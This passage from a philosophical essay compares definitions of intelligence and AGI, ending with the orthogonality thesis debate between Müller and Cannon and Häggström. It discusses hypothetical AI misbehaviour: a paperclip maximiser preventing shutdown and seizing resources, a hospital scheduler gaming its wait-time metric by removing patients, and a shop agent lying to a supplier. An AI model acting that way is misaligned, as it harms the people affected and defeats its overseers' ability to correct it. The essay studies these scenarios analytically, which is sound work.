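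Pezzulo and Levin stress that the cone has many dimensions, including distance, memory, anticipation and the variety of means an agent can use. These need not grow together. A honey bee navigates over a large area but may not plan far into the future. If one fishing company manages ten bays for two seasons and another manages one bay for fifty years, anyone comparing the size of their cones has to decide how to weigh distance against time. A similar difficulty arises in choosing how to weight the environments in Legg and Hutter's measure.

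### Care as what drives intelligence

Another dimension is what Pezzulo and Levin call the "radius of care", the range of outcomes and other beings that an agent includes in its goals. They think intelligence and this radius help each other grow. Thomas Doctor and colleagues, including Levin, argued in 2022 that care drives intelligence. Roughly, an agent has a problem only if it cares how something turns out, so an agent that cares about more things has more problems to solve and more reason to become good at solving them.

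Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, apply the idea to AI design. They describe "boundless care", a Buddhist ideal, as unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings, without favouritism. They would build this care into an AI system's model of the world, along with mindfulness, a readiness to revise its goals, and a weaker boundary between self and others. When they prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reflect on these principles, it did better on AILuminate, a test of how safely models respond to hazardous requests.

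That result shows that a prompt can make a model's answers safer, but not whether care drives intelligence. Researchers could test whether it does by training otherwise identical systems to pursue narrower and wider sets of concerns, then comparing how well they solve problems unrelated to any of those concerns.

Pezzulo and Levin's functional sense of care also differs from boundless care, which means wanting things to go well for others. In the functional sense, an agent cares about whatever its goals include. The head of a secret police force who tracks a million families for twenty years cares about all of them in this sense, because he wants to know where they are and what they say. An agent could therefore have an enormous cognitive light cone and no compassion.

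### Planetary intelligence

The astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker apply the idea to whole planets. They define a planet as intelligent when collective knowledge operates across the whole planet and becomes part of how its life, air, water and rock work together. They build on the Gaia theory of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, which holds that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable.

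Frank, Grinspoon and Walker look for five properties. The planet should behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts alone, and networks should link its living and non-living systems. Information should carry meaning for the system, as a sugar gradient does for a bacterium swimming up it. Many partly independent agents should produce overall patterns that in turn change how the agents behave. Finally, the system should be autopoietic, which means that it continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. They use these properties to distinguish four stages:

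| Stage | On Earth | How life or technology affects the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | Before about 2.5 billion years ago | Life has too little influence to steady the planet |
| Mature biosphere | From about 2.5 billion years ago | Life strongly affects the air and climate, and may help stabilise them |
| Immature technosphere | Today | Industry changes the planet quickly and by accident |
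| Mature technosphere | Not yet reached | A civilisation deliberately keeps itself and the biosphere going |

The technosphere is the sum of human technology and the systems that run it, including transport, communications and bureaucracy. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker rank today's Earth below a mature biosphere with no technology, because human activity undermines the conditions that civilisation needs. They see early signs of improvement in the response to CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists detected the damage and worked out its cause, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals. The response fit every part of the family's definition of intelligence, although separate governments made the decisions.

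Timing matters here, as it does in the fishery. Frank and his colleagues compare how fast a civilisation grows with how fast the climate responds on its own. If the civilisation grows faster, it may take only a few generations to push temperatures past what it can tolerate. In one simplified model, which starts from Earth's conditions in 1850, the population grows for centuries and then falls by half within 300 years. The result shows that such a collapse is possible under the model's assumptions, but it isn't a forecast.

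The earlier stages are more controversial. Critics of the Gaia theory have argued that natural selection could not produce a self-regulating planet, although later researchers have proposed ways it could. Nautilus' *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) reports one of Frank's examples: if sunlight increased by 10%, certain bacteria would release chemicals that made the Earth reflect more light, which would bring the temperature back down. Even if that feedback works as he describes, one could call it chemistry rather than intelligence. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker would reply that changes in the air are signals only on a planet with living things to receive them.

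### Staying viable

Frank took part in a meeting about the nature of intelligence, held in October 2024 according to Island of Knowledge's *The many kinds of intelligence*. The cosmologist Marcelo Gleiser, who helped to found the Island of Knowledge think tank, describes the outcome in Big Think's *The case for expanding the definition of intelligence*. The group came to see intelligence as the ability of a system, whether a cell, a plant, a mind or a civilisation, to "perceive, adapt, relate, and react within its context to ensure its viability".

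Evan Thompson, a philosopher who took part, gave a reason for tying intelligence to survival. Living things have problems, he argued, because they have to keep themselves alive. A cell must constantly rebuild itself or die, so whether there is food nearby matters to it. Thompson thinks the intelligence of living things is less about solving problems than about defining them. His argument resembles the one that care drives intelligence, but it starts from metabolism.

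Values guided the choice of definition. According to Nautilus, Gleiser wanted a new one because he thinks people are pursuing infinite growth on a finite planet, and he asked what kind of intelligence had led them to do so. A definition chosen for that reason could still be good, but given its origin, it is unsurprising that our civilisation falls short of it.

The viability definition isn't goal-neutral either, because it gives every system the same goal of keeping itself going. Some excellent work has a different goal. The international campaign to eradicate smallpox found the remaining cases, predicted where the disease would spread, coordinated health workers in many countries, and closed down once it had succeeded. It would have been more viable if it had left some smallpox in the world to justify further funding. Gleiser could answer that the relevant system was humanity, which the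 campaign helped to stay viable. That is a sensible answer, but it means that someone has to choose the system before applying the definition.

### Viable for whom

The choice of system is a bigger problem when the system that survives harms others. A tumour responds to its surroundings, recruits blood vessels and spreads, so over a few months it does well by several of these definitions. Most tumours fail over a longer span because they kill their host and die with it. But one cancer in dogs, which passes from animal to animal during mating, has outlived the dog it began in by thousands of years.

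Pezzulo and Levin's account suggests a better reply. Healthy cells cooperate to build and repair structures as large as an organ, whereas tumour cells mostly pursue goals on the scale of a single cell. The tumour therefore has a smaller cognitive light cone than the tissue it replaces, however long the tumour lasts.

That reply doesn't help with a tyranny, because a tyrant's goals can be huge. The owner with the armed guards can count the fish accurately, predict their growth, coordinate hundreds of people and plan centuries ahead. She does well on every part of the definition even though the villagers go hungry.

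In an essay on his book, Agüera y Arcas (2025) offers a more general defence. He accepts that understanding other minds lets people deceive and manipulate one another as well as cooperate. But he guesses that cooperation did more to drive the evolution of intelligence, because it tends to benefit both individuals and their group, while a contest that one person wins at another's expense tends to harm the group (with exceptions, such as restaurants competing to serve the best lunch). If so, tyrannies should tend to lose out to more cooperative societies. But people can cooperate closely in order to dominate outsiders, and some slave-owning societies lasted for centuries. Even if tyrannies usually fail, that is no reason to call the ones that last unintelligent.

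Frank, Grinspoon and Walker say that a planet under a benevolent dictator would arguably not have planetary intelligence, because the control would be local and not planetary. This reason excludes kind and cruel dictators alike. It wouldn't exclude a society whose members all enforced a cruel custom on one another, because that society would have no central ruler.

A defender could instead enlarge the system to include the victims, so that the villagers are part of what has to stay viable. Gleiser does this when he says that collective well-being has to cover all forms of life. However, a whole can survive and even improve while most of its members die. About 2.4 billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to most living things at the time. In Frank's account, as Nautilus recounts it, this caused a mass extinction and an ice age, after which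 life learned to use oxygen, an ozone layer formed and the biosphere matured. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker acknowledge the difficulty, writing that the first question about sustainability is whom it is for, and that planetary intelligence is as much a moral question as a scientific one.

The remaining option is to put the values into the definition. Yuria Celidwen, an Indigenous scholar at the Tuscan meeting, recalled asking her father what intelligence was after a teacher told her that she lacked it. He said that their people thought of it as how we nourish our relationships with other people, animals, plants and the elements. By that standard, the owner with the guards is not intelligent. Gleiser's own wording also brings in values to some extent, since he describes an intelligent system as striving to remain "alive and vibrant", and a starving village may be alive without being vibrant.

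This solves the problem of the tyranny, but "vibrant" is a thick concept, like "healthy". People who disagree about how to live will disagree about which villages are vibrant. Anyone who relies on the word in a definition therefore has to say who decides what is good, as does anyone whose definition requires practical wisdom. A defender can avoid that question by using "viable" in the narrow sense of continuing to exist, but then has to accept that the tyranny may be intelligent.

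### What can be measured

Researchers can measure some of what these accounts describe by disturbing a system and seeing whether it recovers. Biologists have moved tadpoles' eyes to their tails, where the optic nerves connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain. Pezzulo and Levin report that the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. In another experiment, biologists put flatworms in a barium solution that destroyed their heads. The worms changed the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes and grew new heads that could tolerate barium. Such experiments can show whether a system reaches a result by a route it has never used before. They don't measure the size of its cognitive light cone, because there is no unit for it.

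Claims about prediction can also be tested, but only with repeated trials. Monica Gagliano, an ecologist at the Tuscan meeting, and some physicists recorded electrical signals in spruce trees in the Dolomites. The signals synchronised fourteen hours before a solar eclipse, first in the oldest trees and then in the younger ones. Gagliano interprets this as the old trees remembering the signs of an eclipse and warning the rest. Coincidence is hard to rule out with one eclipse and a few trees, and Nautilus acknowledges that the sample was too small for grand conclusions. Recordings from several eclipses and many ordinary days would show whether the trees synchronise at other times too.

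*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) comes closer to a general measure. Hochberg separates solving, which reduces the uncertainty in the step at hand, from planning, which divides a complex goal into a good sequence of steps. Finding the fish today is solving, and deciding how many to leave for each later season is planning. He proposes equations that express intelligence either in units of information or relative to the difficulty of the goal, which depends on the ability of the system pursuing it. In principle, the equations could be used to compare a bacterium with a person, each on goals that are hard for it. But Hochberg says that researchers cannot yet readily test his framework from first principles.

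Agüera y Arcas doubts that a single number could capture intelligence, since people who are brilliant at one thing are often poor at another. He does suggest one test for AI, a set of unresolved mathematical conjectures. Any score above zero would show that a system had done something correct and new. It would be a demanding test of mathematical creativity, but it wouldn't measure how well a system influences its own future or persists through time.

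Researchers can estimate, at least in a model, how fast a planet's population grows relative to how fast its climate responds, but the five properties are still only descriptions. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker chart how much of each property a planet has at each stage, but they say the chart is schematic, so it illustrates their ranking of the stages and is not evidence for it.

Viability is easier to measure once somebody has made it specific. A biologist could estimate the probability that the bay will hold at least 500 tonnes of fish in every season for the next fifty years, and another biologist with the same data and model should get about the same answer. But somebody first has to choose the 500 tonnes and the fifty years, and decide whether to measure the survival of the fish, the fishing business or the village.

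## Which systems count as intelligent

Whether a system counts as intelligent can depend on what people include in it, because a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. It can also depend on the tasks they judge it by, since a chess program that beats every human can't do everyday tasks such as cooking.

### Six cases

The table applies one definition from each of the three families to six systems.

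| System | Achieves goals in many environments | Examines its own goals | Senses, models and coordinates to keep going | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely. It controls one temperature. | No. It can't question its setting. | No. It has no model and doesn't maintain itself. | Unit: a household that services its own boiler does maintain itself. |
| Bacterium | A little. It finds food in changing conditions. | No. It can't represent a goal as something to revise. | Yes, on a small scale. It follows sugar and rebuilds itself. | Unit: a colony can survive a drug that kills most of its cells. |
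| Chess program | A little. It is superb at one game. | No. It can't decide that chess is a waste of time. | No. It looks many moves ahead but does nothing to keep itself running. | Tasks: it comes top if only chess counts. |
| Company | Yes. It can hire people for almost any task. | Sometimes. A board can drop a harmful product. | Yes, while it stays in business. | Unit: able employees can make up a badly run company. |
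| Biosphere | Unclear. Somebody has to say what its goals and actions are. | No, unless the people in it count. | Yes, if life really does help to keep the planet habitable. | Unit: it may or may not include people and their technology. |
| Language-model agent | Yes, for a wide range of tasks on a computer. | Partly. It can criticise a goal but usually pursues the one in its instructions. | Partly. It can run a simulated shop for a year, but people keep its computers running. | Both: it may or may not include its tools, and physical tasks may or may not count. |

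Definitions within a family can also classify the same system differently. Pezzulo and Levin treat a setpoint as a goal, so a thermostat has a tiny cognitive light cone on their account. Thompson ties intelligence to staying alive, which excludes the thermostat.

Whether the biosphere counts as intelligent depends partly on a disputed fact. On Sutton's test, supporters of the Gaia theory can say that the biosphere has a goal, such as keeping its temperature steady, while critics can say that chemistry explains its behaviour well enough without one.

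A chess program's low rank in intelligence depends on which tasks are counted. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that narrow AI appears below humans on a single scale of intelligence because it can do only a small range of things, even though it often does them better than humans. That ranking gives breadth more weight than depth, but a grandmaster looking for a practice partner would give more weight to depth.

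Some systems can be compared without choosing weights. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that humans are clearly more general than thermostats. But he thinks many animals, companies and governments, as well as Wikipedia and some neural networks, differ too much from humans for either to be "more general". He suspects that people borrowed the idea of general intelligence from the universal Turing machine. Nobody has shown that a similarly universal kind of intelligence exists, since even the best agent on Legg and Hutter's measure is best only for one set of weights.

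### Individuals and groups

*Unsocial Intelligence* distinguishes the question of whether a group can be intelligent from the question of whether researchers should test a system alone or among others. For example, a researcher can test one model in a crowded market, as in the Vending-Bench Arena, or give a whole company a puzzle to solve by itself. Bostrom counts firms, gossip networks and countries as collective intelligences, and he compares machines with both individual people and the whole of humanity.

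Whether a machine looks superhuman can depend on whether it is compared with one person or with a group. Suppose an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer run a firm, and each can pass the exam in their own field but not the other two. A language model that passed all three exams would outperform each of them but only match the firm as a whole.

It is also hard to say where a language model begins and ends. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between one user's conversation and another's an hour later. The reader argues that people draw these boundaries by convention, much as they treat strips of green paper as dollars, and concludes that there may be no "something" there to be intelligent. But a dollar can still buy bread, and we can sensibly ask whether a company plans well even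 though its boundaries are also a human convention.

The objection does give people a reason to say which unit they are judging. A model that starts every conversation afresh can't remember a customer's name from one week to the next, but the same model can if it saves notes to a file. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define learning from experience as changing one's "internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal, so they could count the notes as learning. Someone who counted only changes to the model's weights would say it had learned nothing.

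A unit can also be too large. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess or translating. Saying that AI can do all these things combines the results of several systems, which makes "AI" look more general than any of them. The criticism applies less to a single language model that can translate, write code and explain a contract.

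### The choices in a definition of AGI

People began using the term "artificial general intelligence" partly to distinguish broad systems from narrow ones like the chess program. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. In 2002 Shane Legg suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a book title.

*Unsocial Intelligence* classifies definitions of AGI by the choices behind them. One of its main examples is "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, proposed to give researchers a common language for measuring progress. The table lists five of the choices.

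| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | OpenAI counts work that people pay for. | Morris and colleagues also count things that people value for other reasons. |
| Embodiment | Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee. | Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. |
| Process or outcome | Some definitions require human-like processes or consciousness. | Morris and colleagues look only at what a system can accomplish. |
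| Generality | Goertzel requires a system to carry knowledge from one goal or context to another. | Bostrom thinks a system could match human performance without general intelligence. |
| Individual or group | Most tests examine one model at a time. | Bostrom includes firms and humanity as a whole. |

*Unsocial Intelligence* calls the exclusion of physical tasks "unexplained", because making coffee is no harder to score than writing an essay. One practical reason for it is that researchers can run a written test thousands of times overnight. But if developers build what they can test easily, the choice will affect office workers and cleaners at different times, which people may care about.

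Experiments could answer part of the question of whether to define intelligence by process or by outcome. Nobody knows yet whether a machine needs human-like processes to match everything humans do. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that a definition shouldn't settle this in advance. If engineers built a machine that did everything a person could by a very different method, a definition that required human-like processes would class the machine as unintelligent and obscure the discovery that those processes aren't necessary.

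### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* describes this as perhaps the definition that is most open about its values. The definition doesn't rank goals, so its values lie in which tasks it counts, and that depends on what people will pay for them.

The word "most" is ambiguous without a unit. Imagine an economy with 2 million programmers who each earn $150,000 and 6 million carers who each earn $30,000. A highly autonomous system outperforms humans at programming but can't wash or feed anybody. Programming accounts for $300 billion of the $480 billion in wages, or about 63%, so the system is AGI if "most" is measured by wages. But only 25% of the workers are programmers, so it isn't AGI if "most" is measured by the number of workers. The wage total also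 excludes unpaid work, such as looking after a parent.

Whether a system counts as AGI by the money standard can also change when prices change. If competition from the system cut programmers' pay to $50,000, programming would fall to about 36% of wages. The system would then no longer count as AGI, even though it had not become any worse.

Other economic tests have similar problems. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, used an even narrower standard when he said that AGI had already arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

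Money can also depend on the definition. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions that OpenAI has contract clauses triggered by AGI. If such a clause used profit as its test for AGI, a company could meet it by raising its prices, without changing its model.

### The case that AGI is already here

In the *Nature* comment article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, argue that it does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They predicted that people would come to see the models of the time as the first true examples of AGI, much as they now see ENIAC, a computer from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

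Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They assume that humans have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator doesn't. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that their criterion combines breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

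They infer intelligence from behaviour, as people do with one another, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
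- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Current models meet the first two tiers, according to Chen and colleagues. They don't require the third, because hardly any human meets it.

Much of their case rests on dropping requirements that they think people apply only to machines. They don't require perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of every field, since nobody has it. They don't require learning from few examples either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They also don't require a system to set its own goals. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as giving accurate answers but only when asked. They treat speed and profitability as possible results of intelligence, not as part of it.

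The argument about perfection is convincing, because a standard that excludes every human is a poor standard for human-level intelligence. The argument about bodies is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story replies that the alien might be intelligent and still fail to meet their definition, which refers to tasks humans can do. Controlling one's movements may count as a cognitive task, and the alien can't do it. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but someone would then have to decide which exceptions matter.

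Ma and Narayanan give a better reason not to require a body. They define intelligence as motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience, and argue that a program could have all four without a body. It would need grounding, which means that its symbols get their meaning from something outside themselves, such as the results of its actions on the internet. Their hypothetical agent earns money online by selling code and data processing, learns which work pays best and does more of it. The argument gives weaker support for counting a model that only answers questions as intelligent, because it requires the system to act and learn from the results.

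Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, raises a related objection to the oracle. He finds it plausible that a *generally* intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Accurate answers show that the oracle is intelligent, but not that its intelligence is general in this sense. The oracle can count as generally intelligent if "general" means covering a wide range of subjects, but not if it means adapting to whatever happens.

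### The replies

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible ability in unfamiliar situations, and that some researchers have weakened the term to mean good benchmark scores. Developers can train models on a benchmark or on similar questions, so a model that scores high may not do as well in ordinary work.

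They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In their main example, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often classified the sources the same way people did. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

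This is hard to reconcile with their appeal to Legg and Hutter as a source for the original standard. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two agents that act alike in every environment, whatever happens inside them. The objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because nobody can test a model in every environment, and knowing how it reaches its answers helps predict what it will do in the untested ones.

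Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI-driven automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms see economically meaningful returns. But firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so disappointing returns may be due more to the firms than to the models. They also say that language models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks, but they were judging the models of early 2026. GPT-6 Sol has since run a simulated shop for a year at a profit, though Andon Labs supplied the goal.

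In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating both people and language models as black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so intelligence is the best explanation available. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour well enough without intelligence. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if there were evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

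That condition is too strict. If neuroscientists explained every human decision through the behaviour of neurons, people would still be intelligent. "Predicting the next token" also describes what training rewards and what the model outputs, but doesn't explain how the model computes that token when the text is a multiplication problem. Similarly, a biologist who knows that natural selection produced the eye still has to find out how it focuses. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

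The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the objection about process more carefully in his comments on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible message, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence can't just be producing good replies. This is a strong argument against defining intelligence purely by behaviour, but a weaker one against using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A table with an entry for every 100-word message from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would need 10^300 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that handles such messages must be doing something other than looking them all up. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible to build but thinks language models show that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

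A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that comparing machines with individual humans unfairly favours the machines, because no human has so much data, memory and energy. The commenter would compare a machine with a person who uses as much energy and space. That would be a sensible measure of efficiency, but a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has little reason to care how much electricity it took.

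### Facts and definitions

A complete and accurate record of how a model performs on every task would settle the factual disagreements but not those about definitions. It would show whether benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work, a question on which Chen and colleagues disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues. But Conner could still ask whether a system that waits for instructions is general, and Maudlin and Vannacci could still say that no record of behaviour is enough.

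Some disagreements about whether a system is intelligent involve both facts and values. Researchers can measure how often a model invents facts, but deciding how often a generally intelligent system may do so takes a value judgement. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that beat humans on advanced mathematics problems and sometimes fail at primary-school ones. Two people could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the failures matter more than the successes.

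Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, argue that definitions of AI differ more because of philosophical presuppositions than because of disagreement over evidence. That fits Maudlin and Vannacci better than it fits Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggests that current language models aren't intelligent because real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. This is partly a definition, but it also implies that the models would do badly on problems unlike any in their training, which researchers can test. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says in the same article that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

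Forecasts of when AGI will arrive mix the two as well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there", while Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is possible within five years. These estimates can't be compared until both men say what they would count as AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the *Nature* article, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. On this view, human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That answer is reasonable, provided that someone specifies the senses.

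### What follows from a verdict

Chen and colleagues' criterion for general intelligence allows for mistakes and doesn't require a system to act on its own. A hospital manager who accepts that current models meet it therefore still doesn't know whether to let one prescribe drugs. The manager needs to know how often the model gets doses wrong and whether it can detect when its answers are uncertain.

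Calling a system intelligent can also mislead people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people who overestimate AI may give it unearned trust and authority. That is a good reason for caution, but a system can do harm without being AGI. For example, a narrow program that runs a shop can lie to a supplier and cause the supplier to lose money.

If a system met OpenAI's definition, that would matter more directly for jobs, since machines could then outperform people at most paid work. A government could plan for lower wages or lost tax revenue, though it would also need to know which jobs were affected and how much the machines cost to run. If a system met a definition based on good judgement about goals, people would have some reason to give it more discretion, provided they accepted the test's standard for good goals.

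Whether a model or the company using it counts as the intelligent system affects who is held responsible for a decision. If an insurer's language model rejects valid claims, a regulator who looks only at the model may ask the developer to retrain it. One who treats the whole company as the system will also ask who wrote the instructions, whether any employee reviewed the rejections, and whether managers earned bonuses for keeping payments low.

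One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks people care about human-level intelligence mainly because they need to decide whether language models are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. None of these definitions is enough to decide that. For example, nobody thinks a company feels pain, although it does well on two of the three definitions in the table of cases.

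## Which harms count as failures of intelligence

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten the average wait for surgery, which is 90 days. One system books two operations into the same theatre at the same time, the schedule collapses, and the average rises to 110 days. Another removes patients from the list if they miss a single phone call, and the average falls to 60 days. Both systems harm patients, but people who define intelligence differently will disagree about which harm shows a lack of it.

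| Definition of intelligence | Double-booking the theatre | Removing patients from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | A failure of intelligence, because the system missed its goal. | A success of intelligence and a failure of alignment. |
| Good judgement about goals | A failure of skill, though the goal may be sound. | A failure of intelligence, because a low average isn't worth having at this price. |
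| Sensing, modelling and coordinating to keep going | A failure to model the theatre and coordinate the staff. | It depends on which system has to keep going. |

Removing patients from the list is a failure of sensing if the hospital has to keep going, because the hospital used the list to know who needed surgery. But if only the scheduling program has to keep going, the removal may not count as a failure, since an average that makes the program look good may keep it in use for years.

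The goal-neutral verdict also depends on which goal people use to judge the system. The system that removed patients achieved the goal in its instructions but not the hospital's goal of operating on people sooner. Calling this a failure of alignment rather than capability means judging the system's skill by the goal it pursued instead of the one its users intended.

### The orthogonality thesis

The goal-neutral classification relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, an agent could exist at almost any point on it. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as the goal of becoming stupid.

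Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. While it is weak, it might run a factory well. If it became far better than people at planning, the same goal would give it reasons to acquire all the metal and energy it could and to prevent anyone from switching it off. In the usual version, it turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people, without hating any of them. The example also relies on a separate claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that survival, self-improvement and resources are useful for almost any final goal.

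The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. It also depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word roughly for skill at working out means to ends. If intelligence included good judgement about goals, the thesis would be false by definition. Bostrom's usage doesn't make it true by definition, though, because a follower of Kant could say that any agent able to plan that well would also recognise what morality requires and act on it.

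### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. An existential risk here is a risk of human extinction. They set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
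3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon say that "intelligence" in premise 1 means general intelligence, the kind that people have, only more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In premise 2, they say, the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the word changes meaning between them.

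They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They think premise 2 becomes implausible if both premises are about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could come to see this as a strange way to spend a life. A machine better than people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

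If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, for example that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving between frames. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that could widen its frame this far would never consider whether winning at Go was worthwhile.

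Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo called AlphaGo+++. According to the standard argument, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", or conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. The line between these thoughts seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

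They accept that a badly designed instrumental system could do very significant damage. They told readers who challenged the paper that they were not denying existential risk from AI, but were looking for a sound argument for it and had not found one.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but asks what standard the machine would use to judge that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be keeping its current goal.

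A paperclip maximiser can still change its goal, but only when doing so serves that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because that is the way to get the most paperclips.

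According to Häggström, AlphaGo+++ could also consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but might not conclude that they were all true. It could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would prevent it from believing so. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, then killing all humans does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. If it means causing suffering or breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree that killing everyone has negative utility and not care.

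The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

That assumption would be wrong if what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who learns them will act on them. A paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks people should assign it some probability. For example, someone who gave it a 30% chance, and thought the risk of catastrophe was 10% if it was false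 and zero if it was true, would put the overall risk at 7%.

Even if intelligence did make a machine moral, people might not be safe. Häggström considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the best way to turn matter into pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace them with something that produces more of it.

### Which step fails

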